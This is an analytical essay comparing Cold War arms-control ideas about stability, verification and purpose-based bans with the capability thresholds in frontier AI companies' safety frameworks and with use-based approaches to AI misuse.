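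This argument is weaker as a reason to ignore hardware, because Schelling's formula also covers aggressive leaders. A leader in that game waits as long as the chance of being attacked is below 1 − *Qh*. Suppose an aggressive leader values a successful surprise attack (*h*) at 1.5, compared with 1 for peace. If the attack's chance of success (*Q*) is 0.8, the limit is −0.2, and the leader attacks even if there is no chance of being attacked. If the rival hides its missiles and *Q* drops to 0.1, the limit rises to 0.85, and the same leader, with the same aims, waits unless the chance of being attacked reaches 85%. Survivable weapons arguably matter more against an aggressive rival than against a cautious one, who would probably have waited anyway.

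Another problem is who judges the purpose. Payne and Dodge think some American missile defence is prudent and stabilising because American aims are defensive. Russia and China, which presumably regard their own aims as defensive too, called the Golden Dome plan highly destabilising in their 2025 statement. The delegates in Geneva had the same argument about battleships, although they could agree on how big a battleship was.

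### Politics before weapons

The strategist Colin Gray spent much of his career attacking the idea that arms races cause wars, and he titled a 1993 book *Weapons Don't Make War*. In a chapter for Colby and Gerson, he and C. Dale Walton argue that nuclear weapons no more caused the Cold War than tanks and aircraft carriers caused the Second World War. In their view, the superpowers mistrusted each other for reasons of ideology, history and geography, and the arms race was a symptom of that mistrust.

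The best evidence for this view comes from 1989, when the nuclear balance was almost the same as in 1988 but communist governments in Eastern Europe were in upheaval and nobody could safely predict how Moscow would respond. Deep cuts in nuclear forces became possible once the political conflict was over, which suggests that peace helped arms control more than the other way round. Gray also argued in 1980 that stability can't be studied neutrally, because every claim about it depends on a theory of how to deter.

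The example shows that danger can change even when the weapons do not. It does not refute the defenders of the typology, who claim that changing the weapons affects the danger under the same politics.

The historian Francis Gavin supports Gray's side with more cases in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*. He points out that Britain and France had the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century but never came close to fighting over it. He also thinks Schelling's generation misread the First World War as an accident of mobilisation timetables, when most historians now attribute it to deliberate political choices.

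Gavin's most awkward case for the typology is the missile crisis of the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, and NATO answered with weapons that included the American Pershing II. American negotiators had earlier named mobility and reduced vulnerability as marks of a stabilising weapon, so Soviet officials could claim that the SS-20 met the American criteria. The deployments still led to the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War. However, Gavin also lists the Pershing II among the counterforce weapons that arguably worked against stability. It was both hard to find and good at destroying targets, so a typology based only on how hard a weapon is to find would misclassify it.

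Gavin's larger point is that the United States did not always want stability. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on how to use nuclear weapons if the fighting went badly. He wrote that the aim should be to frighten Soviet leaders with a rising risk of general war, and that destroying the target was incidental. At about the same time, he was publishing a book with Morton Halperin on how to keep military technology from causing a war that neither superpower wanted. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected to the memo's approach because if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided that a full first strike made sense.

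Gavin traces the contradiction to American aims. The United States had promised to defend West Germany against larger conventional forces, partly to keep the West Germans from building their own bomb. That promise was believable only if Washington might use nuclear weapons first. Fully accepting mutual vulnerability would have undermined the promise, so the United States kept buying counterforce weapons even after the arms treaties of 1972. The Berlin problem eased in 1963 through an implicit bargain that Washington would keep West Germany non-nuclear and Moscow would stop pressing its demands on the city. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority at the time, which, according to the usual theory, should have made things worse.

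Gavin concludes that what states want to do with new technologies, including artificial intelligence, may matter more than which ones they have. Others go further and call AI arms control a category error. But his Berlin evidence also supports classifying weapons by their effect on stability, because a strategy of frightening the other side with a risk of nuclear war works only if some weapons and actions raise that risk. A government may know which weapons are destabilising and buy them for that reason. This is an objection to making stability the main goal of policy, and it does little to undermine the classification of weapons.

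### A smaller claim that is easier to defend

In his chapter "Reclaiming Strategic Stability", James Acton answers the critics by defining instability more narrowly, so that only strikes and build-ups that come from fear of the other side's first use count as instability.

Acton, writing in Colby and Gerson, answers much of Gray's case. He agrees that the main causes of conflict are political and says that nobody serious ever denied it. The claim was only that once a quarrel is bad enough for nuclear war to seem possible, neither side should feel pushed to fire by fear of being hit first.

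Acton also has a good reply to the charge of mirror-imaging. The political scientist David Yost had collected evidence that Soviet leaders rejected the American idea of mutual vulnerability and prepared to fight a nuclear war. Acton argues that this makes crisis stability more important, because a government that plans to pre-empt is the one that needs to believe its rival sees no benefit in striking first. If both sides could credibly renounce pre-emption, nobody would need the concept of crisis stability. The United States could also pursue it without Soviet agreement, for example by putting its own missiles in submarines.

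Acton is less convincing on arms races. Some American analysts had expected the Soviet Union to stop building once it was sure it could retaliate, but it kept building in the 1970s. One study based on interviews with former Soviet officials attributed much of the build-up to arms manufacturers with enough political influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. Acton says the right test is whether fear for the survival of its forces makes a state *start* building, not whether security makes it stop. He thinks such fear did prompt building after the Berlin and Cuban crises, when Moscow authorised a large increase in long-range missiles.

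He takes some of his evidence from the same Pentagon history that Gavin cites to argue that arms racing explains little about what the two sides deployed. The two readings are compatible, since a state can react once to a real weakness without entering an endless cycle of action and reaction. Still, a theory that explains why build-ups begin but not why they continue is of limited help to negotiators who want to end one.

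The narrow definition also leaves out the danger that Payne and Dodge care about. If Russia used a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a conventional war, Acton would not count it as crisis instability, because Russia would not have acted out of fear of an American nuclear strike. He separates the two problems because they may need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Better-protected missiles reduce the fear of a first strike, but a state that relies on nuclear threats because its army is weak may need a stronger army or a conventional arms treaty.

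Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a serious crisis there is a 1% chance that a rival fires out of fear and a 5% chance that it fires to coerce. The United States then deploys accurate new missiles. The rival becomes more afraid, which raises the first risk to 2%, but less confident that coercion will work, which lowers the second to 3%. The missiles are destabilising on Acton's definition, yet the total risk has fallen from 6% to 5%. Whether real missiles have this effect is disputed. But Payne and Dodge are right that classing a weapon as destabilising does not settle whether to build it, and Acton agrees, since he treats stability as one criterion among several.

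### The Trident II missile

The Trident II (D-5), an American submarine-launched missile from the last years of the Cold War, is accurate enough to threaten silos. Gavin includes it among the counterforce systems that the United States bought after 1972. A typology based on weapon type would still class it as stabilising, like other submarine-launched missiles, but they were classed that way partly because the early ones were inaccurate.

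Suppose North has 100 missiles of this kind at sea with four warheads each, and South has 100 single-warhead missiles in silos. At the 80% kill probability of the earlier examples, North can destroy 96 of South's missiles on average by firing half its own. North has no reason to hurry, but South has reason to fear an attack. South could not protect itself by striking first, because North's missiles would survive. It might instead launch on a doubtful warning, or fire a few weapons to scare North into backing down. Acton thinks limited use of that sort is much more likely than an all-out first strike. South could remove the threat by moving its missiles to hidden submarines, without any change to the Trident.

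The critics are right that the category "submarine-launched missile" has no single effect. START II's exemption for submarine missiles with several warheads left open what those warheads could hit. But analysis is still possible. An analyst needs to know whether the enemy can destroy the missile, whether the missile can destroy the enemy's weapons, and how the enemy has based them, and none of these questions is about anyone's aims.

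A state's aims do decide whether others worry about its weapons. Britain, like the United States, carries Trident II missiles on its submarines, and American planners do not worry about them. But between states that might plausibly fight, good intentions are hard to prove, and weapons like the Trident II make it harder. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces look different and neither has the advantage. Buying only inaccurate submarine missiles would show a rival that a government did not plan to attack silos. The Trident II is accurate enough to threaten silos, so a rival cannot tell from the missile whether a government that buys it might want only a secure way to retaliate.

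## The case for capability thresholds in frontier AI

A government worried about a rival's Trident missiles knows who owns them. An AI company that releases a model to millions of people knows very little about most of them, and if someone steals the model's weights, the company can no longer control who uses it. The company usually has to choose its safeguards before it can learn what anyone wants to do with the model, but it can study the model itself beforehand.

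This is a large part of the case for using capability as the trigger, along with the Frontier Model Forum's point that capability tracks risk more closely than training compute does. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also agree to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

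### If-then commitments

AI companies began publishing thresholds in 2023 with little explanation of how they had chosen them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply the missing reasons. He starts from what he calls an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or even development if they are not ready. The capability that triggers the commitment is a "tripwire".

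One advantage of capability thresholds is that a company that expects dangerous models next year and one that expects them in twenty years can make the same commitment. Neither has to pay for the most expensive safeguards until the capability is close.

Karnofsky wants tripwires only for harmful capabilities that meet four criteria. The capability has to add to the risks society already faces, and it should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The possible damage has to be very large, which he takes to mean a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability also has to be described clearly enough for someone to design a test for it.

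His remaining condition is that the safeguards must be difficult to put in place. If an easy fix exists, a company should apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible, without needing an elaborate commitment. Tripwires are for measures that take long preparation or even new research, such as making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests or protecting its weights from a determined thief.

Large-scale fraud is an example of a risk that these conditions exclude. A model might be very good at it, but banks would probably respond to the first incidents with better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses became catastrophic. A pandemic would give society much less time to adapt. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) likewise includes speed and irreversibility among the features that make a risk suitable for a framework.

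Karnofsky proposes six candidate tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion and one for AI research. He thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the cyber tripwires than for some of the others, and that defenders might gain at least as much as attackers. For persuasion, he suggests the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model, since a ban would leave it to people willing to break the rules.

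This concession matters because a company that finds its model is extremely persuasive has learned only that it should investigate, whereas one that finds its model can coach a novice through making a pathogen knows roughly what to do next. Developers also disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their frameworks. Google DeepMind still includes harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out and left it to other policies. The argument for capability thresholds is strongest for biological weapons, which are also the best example of how the procedure works.

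### From a threat to a decision

The procedure begins with a threat scenario. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might contribute to it, or start from a model's capability and ask what harm it might lead to. In Karnofsky's scenario, someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no relevant expertise, tries to produce and release a biological weapon. Few people today have the necessary skills, and even fewer want to use them this way. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging pictures and video, although researchers were still testing that claim when he wrote. A model as good as the expert would give the same coaching to anyone with access to it.

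An example with invented numbers shows why this could matter so much. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 have the skills to make such a weapon and 100 would use one. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If a model enables one in ten of the 100 willing people to make one, the expected number rises to about 10, a thousandfold increase without any change in people's intent.

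The next step is to identify the capability that would make the scenario possible. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example from Meta, "PhD level proficiency in biology", but Karnofsky's tripwire is closer to the threat. It is a model that can advise the novice as effectively as a human expert, giving the novice a substantial chance of success.

The company then has to turn this into a threshold. The relevant one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

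Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold is harder than writing the threshold. The ideal experiment would give determined novices some basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can ask people to work with a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties, and can concentrate on the hardest steps. Karnofsky calls the most demanding feasible test a "limit eval".

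Simpler tests, such as multiple-choice questions, can make it unnecessary to run the limit eval. If a model cannot answer questions that any competent adviser could, it would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A high score is much less informative, because answering questions about a weapon is far easier than guiding someone through making one. If a model passes the limit eval, Karnofsky proposes that the company assume a strong possibility that it has the capability, because no practical way remains to show otherwise.

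For this threshold, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing safeguards, which include classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous exchanges), bounties for people who find ways around them, and security controls against theft. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or stealing the weights.

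The last step is deciding whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum separates the threshold for an enabling capability from a later threshold for acceptable training or deployment. A company applies the later threshold to the model with its safeguards in place, so a model can cross the capability threshold and still be released. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on a report that must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. A company whose model crosses the capability threshold therefore has to show more before releasing it.

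### The definitions side by side

Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July 2026. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, the company has kept its own plans separate from its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI was still using these levels in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out that its Astra model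 had reached Critical.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) bases its Critical Capability Levels on the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. For each path, the company determines the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow it. Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear at lower levels of capability.

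The table compares the three companies' chemical and biological thresholds. People often shorten the names of Anthropic's two thresholds to CB-1 and CB-2. DeepMind's entry uses the wording of version 3.0.

| Developer and version | Level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
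| Anthropic, 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy a new weapon, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, 2 (15 April 2025) | High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, 2 (15 April 2025) | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or use connected equipment to complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
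| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (22 September 2025) | CBRN uplift level 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |

"Uplift" is how much a model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

The thresholds for AI research contain more numbers. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain,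 because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Critical level, which includes a faster pace of progress, such as a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If automation tripled the pace of progress at both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's figure for Critical.

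Numerical thresholds are easier to set for AI research because a company can measure how much its own research speeds up without hurting anyone. Google DeepMind adds that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is useful evidence. But some of this evidence arrives only once the acceleration has begun. Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

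### Where the judgement is hidden

The biological definitions depend mostly on four words, and a careful reader could apply each of them in more than one way.

"Significantly" has no numerical definition. If the model in the invented country enabled only one in a thousand would-be attackers to succeed, instead of one in ten, the number of capable attackers would rise from 0.01 to about 0.1. That is still roughly a tenfold increase, but it amounts to one capable attacker for every ten countries of that size. Whether this is significant depends on whether one considers the relative increase or the total. OpenAI's "meaningful" has the same problem.

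Companies also describe the "novice" differently. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate STEM degree, whereas OpenAI specifies a basic *relevant* technical background. A physics graduate clearly fits Anthropic's description but may not fit OpenAI's. DeepMind's wording refers to resources instead, so it might exclude a wealthy person with no scientific training.

It is hard to decide whether a modified version of a known pathogen counts as "novel". OpenAI's benchmark is an agent comparable to a novel one in the most dangerous class used by the US Centers for Disease Control. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by defining its threshold in terms of the people a model could replace. The threshold covers work that, with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. This is easier to picture, but someone still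 has to decide when a model is as good as such a specialist.

Developers differ most over what counts as "severe". Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum uses for comparison, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths. Anthropic compares novel weapons to COVID-19, which killed millions. DeepMind had not defined the term in the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

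The baseline can matter as much as the wording. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has the tools of 2021. Other developers, including Microsoft and Meta, ask what a model adds to everything already available, including other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can produce "risk creep". If each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 10% over the best model already on the market, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was. A fixed baseline would reveal this cumulative increase, but it could also put a careful company at a disadvantage if a less careful competitor had already released the same capability.

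With a marginal baseline, whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends on other developers' models, much as the danger of a missile depends on how the enemy bases its own missiles. Two models with identical abilities could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one came out a year later.

### How the frameworks scored

Working at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much of this vagueness could be avoided. They scored the twelve published frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores.

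Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantified capability thresholds, where OpenAI stood out because of the one-fifth figure for self-improvement. The companies did somewhat better on describing their thresholds in words, but the best score was only 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

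The gap was worse for safeguards, where no company scored above 10% for stating in numbers how well its protections against misuse must work, such as by requiring that attempts to get around them succeed less than 1% of the time. No company stated the maximum risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. A developer can therefore announce that its model has crossed a threshold, add protections and declare them sufficient, while outsiders have no agreed figure to check this against.

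Some of the low scores reflect the benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and the researchers acknowledge that a firm could do well with a threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

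None of this accounts for the result on numbers. A company could, for instance, commit to treating a threshold as crossed if novices with the model complete a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices with an ordinary search engine. Outsiders could then tell whether the company had kept its word, although they still would not know how many real attacks would follow.

### Why a rough line can still be useful

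The missile examples had a natural threshold, the point where one missile could destroy more than one of the enemy's. Nobody has found a similar threshold for biological uplift. In the invented country, the number of capable attackers rises smoothly with the share who succeed, so no particular value separates safe models from dangerous ones.

Defenders of thresholds can accept that nothing special happens at the exact point where a threshold is set. Nothing special happens to a driver at the legal blood-alcohol limit either, but the limit is useful because drivers know it before they start drinking. Karnofsky describes his tripwires as a sketch and his figures as examples that a company could adjust to its tolerance for risk. He argues that companies should commit to safeguards without waiting for a full analysis, because they are not waiting for one before building larger systems.

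His general principle is that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting the benefits that users lose. Suppose a biological catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and safeguards costing $200 million a year would halve its probability. They are worth having once the model adds more than 0.04% a year, or one in 2,500, to the chance of catastrophe. If the safeguards also block so much useful research that their total cost is $20 billion a year, the threshold rises to 4%. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how much one values the lost research, which a company should decide before the model is finished.

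The cheaper safeguards in this example are worth their cost even if the model is very unlikely to be dangerous, which is a reason to act well before anyone is sure that it is. Google DeepMind builds in this kind of margin by setting an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level, designed to be triggered if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

The margin depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. If a score of 80 on some test marks the dangerous level, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the company tests every three months, a model could gain 15 points between tests. If the testers might also have missed 10 points by failing to bring out the model's best performance, the alert should go off at 55. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the company has to lower the alert to 40 or test every six weeks. DeepMind's framework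 allows both.

A margin makes errors in the threshold less dangerous but causes more false alarms. A company that sets the alert at 40 will spend time and money on models that could not have helped anyone build a weapon, and if it adds classifiers as a precaution, they will block some biology students' harmless questions. Defenders can reasonably reply that these mistakes are easier to reverse than a pandemic.

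The harder problem is how much the companies have really agreed in advance. If a model sets off an alert but DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may change the alert threshold. The change could sensibly correct a badly chosen number, or it could be a way to avoid an inconvenient result. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This may be honest while the science is young, but it lets whoever chooses the tests after the model exists make the threshold easier or harder to cross.

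## The case for drawing lines by use, purpose or access

Even a well-chosen test shows only what a model can do, and most of what a general-purpose model can do is harmless. Some scholars therefore think rules should depend on what people do with a technology, why they do it, or who they are. The nuclear policy scholar George Perkovich takes this view of computer code, which a state can use to gather intelligence, influence voters or attack a rival's nuclear forces. In *No Losers*, he argues that states cannot verifiably limit cyber capabilities, so they can at most agree to leave certain targets alone and follow norms of conduct.

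### What inspectors need to see and what they might learn

Nearly all military technology has a civilian counterpart, yet states have managed to limit some of it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why they have limited some technologies and not others.

One factor is distinguishability. Vaynman and Volpe use the term for how easily military activity can be told from civilian activity, while Jervis used it for telling offensive forces from defensive ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs. Distinguishability also depends on how a state deploys the technology and how fast it could convert the civilian version to military use. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian activity are harder to tell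 apart.

The other variable is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors might learn beyond what they need to check compliance, and the less closely states will let them look. A visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector who examines one type of military drone may discover how to defeat others, and a visit to a civilian drone factory may expose trade secrets.

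The two variables give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" where agreements usually fail (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970) |

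Vaynman and Volpe checked these predictions against 24 technologies, and the most persuasive evidence comes from those that changed category. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both missile and space facilities. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from a few well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

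Space weapons became harder to tell apart from peaceful spacecraft. In the 1960s American intelligence agencies were confident that they could tell a scientific satellite from an armed one, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not provide for inspections in orbit. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

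The scheme depends on some debatable classifications. The chemical industry supplies much of the civilian economy, but armies use chemical weapons for only a few missions. Vaynman and Volpe class chemical technology as having few uses because its military uses are few, and they acknowledge that this mix is unusual. If they had classed it by its civilian uses, the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a working treaty in the dead zone.

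Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the evidence of a military AI system's purpose will lie in its code, and states will not want to show rivals code that resembles what they use everywhere else. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies. They suggest that states might do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities, because outsiders can often see the effects of an action even if they cannot inspect the system. They admit that a state could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage. That may be acceptable if the violation is a drone flying too close to a ship, but much less so if it is the release of an engineered pathogen.

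### How the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a purpose

Chlorine purifies drinking water, and the German army used it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. The international ban on poison gas at the time covered only gas released from projectiles. Germany released the chlorine from canisters, which was technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. A list of forbidden chemicals would have a similar weakness, because a state could invent a new one that was not on the list.

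The 1993 convention avoids this problem with a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. The treaty's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), publishes the full text. According to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, and even then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are:

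- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on the chemical being poisonous, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The experts in Geneva had reached much the same view in 1932, concluding that a chemical becomes a weapon only through its use. The rule also covers newly invented chemicals. The treaty's members added the nerve agents known as Novichoks to its lists in 2020, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

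Nobody can see an intention, but inspectors can measure a quantity. A laboratory that keeps a nerve agent to test gas masks needs very little of it, so a ten-tonne stock would contradict that explanation. The treaty's three lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look. They do not define what is banned, as the OPCW text makes clear. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, which are subject to the strictest controls. For the other two, a plant's obligations depend on how much it handles in a year:

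| Chemical | Plant must declare above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The declaration has to state what the chemical is for. Inspectors at a Schedule 2 plant can then check the records and take samples to make sure nobody has diverted any of it. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a Schedule 2 chemical that manufacturers use in ink, but it is also one reaction away from mustard gas. If a plant bought 50 tonnes last year and sold ink containing 42, inspectors can ask what happened to the other 8.

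The inspections are limited, partly because chemical companies pressed for protection of their trade secrets. A plant can receive at most two routine inspections a year under each schedule's rules. A country that declares 100 sites making Schedule 3 or unlisted organic chemicals can receive at most eight routine inspections a year across all of them. A member that suspects cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The treaty also restricts access by allowing members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another.

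The Chemical Weapons Convention draws lines by both purpose and capability. Purpose determines what is illegal, but the schedules sort chemicals by what they can do. Without the schedules, inspectors would have to search the whole chemical industry.

### The same rule without routine inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar criterion. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it does not provide for routine inspections. Inspectors would also learn less from measuring quantities, because a small sample of a living agent can multiply into a large stock.

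Vaynman and Volpe treat this convention as the only agreement reached in their dead zone, and they think its verification problems support their theory. According to Perkovich, Russia has not fully complied with it. He says Russia has also violated the Chemical Weapons Convention by assassinating people with chemical weapons, so routine inspections do not prevent every breach. An assassin needs far less poison than the amounts in the table.

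The two treaties suggest that a ban based on purpose is easier to enforce when there is something to count. In this respect AI is more like biology than chemistry, because copying a model costs almost nothing and misusing it leaves no missing material to detect. But specialised chips can be counted, as can accounts and requests when a company runs the model on its own computers.

### Banning particular military uses

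Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI would be as impractical as a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. But governments of that era restricted particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and today's governments could likewise ban particular military uses of AI if they defined those uses clearly.

One precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness but does not limit a laser's power, so the drafters did not have to predict how lasers would develop. Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban a success so far. However, it is weak evidence that this approach would work for AI, because they also find that arms control works best for weapons of little military value. Armies have many other ways to disable soldiers, whereas many expect AI to transform warfare.

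Limits on use can be fragile. In wartime, complete bans have generally held up better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, because a state that keeps the weapon can quickly abandon a limit on its use. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities, but both had bombers. In August 1940 German crews bombed central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended.

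If a permitted drone and a banned one differ only in their code, the owner can install the banned code after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest several remedies, including continuous monitoring of the software and building the permitted code into the hardware. States could also regulate visible behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels. This would not help with AI in nuclear command systems, which a rival cannot observe.

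Another suggestion is to ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties did something similar when they limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. A ban might well work, but it draws the line by properties that anyone can see instead of by use, because inspectors cannot check the use that caused the worry.

### Judging misuse from a single request

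The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about the AI models that the public uses in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks someone into clicking a dangerous link. The email may contain only a note that a project is due and a request to open a page. The harmful part is the page, which is never shown to the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too.

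They make the same point about disinformation. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, close to where an attack would do damage. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can stop a phishing attack whoever wrote the message. They also want companies that host models to monitor and report misuse, because an account's history is much better evidence of its owner's purpose than a single request.

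Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers. Half the attackers and 1% of everyone else make a certain kind of suspicious request. If the company suspends every account that makes one, it will catch 50 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If it waits for three independent signs, each with the same rates, it will catch 12 or 13 attackers and about one innocent person. Monitoring can therefore make purpose much easier to judge, but in this example the company misses almost 90 attackers, and those it catches have had more time to do harm.

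Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user's purpose. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that work on the model is not useless.

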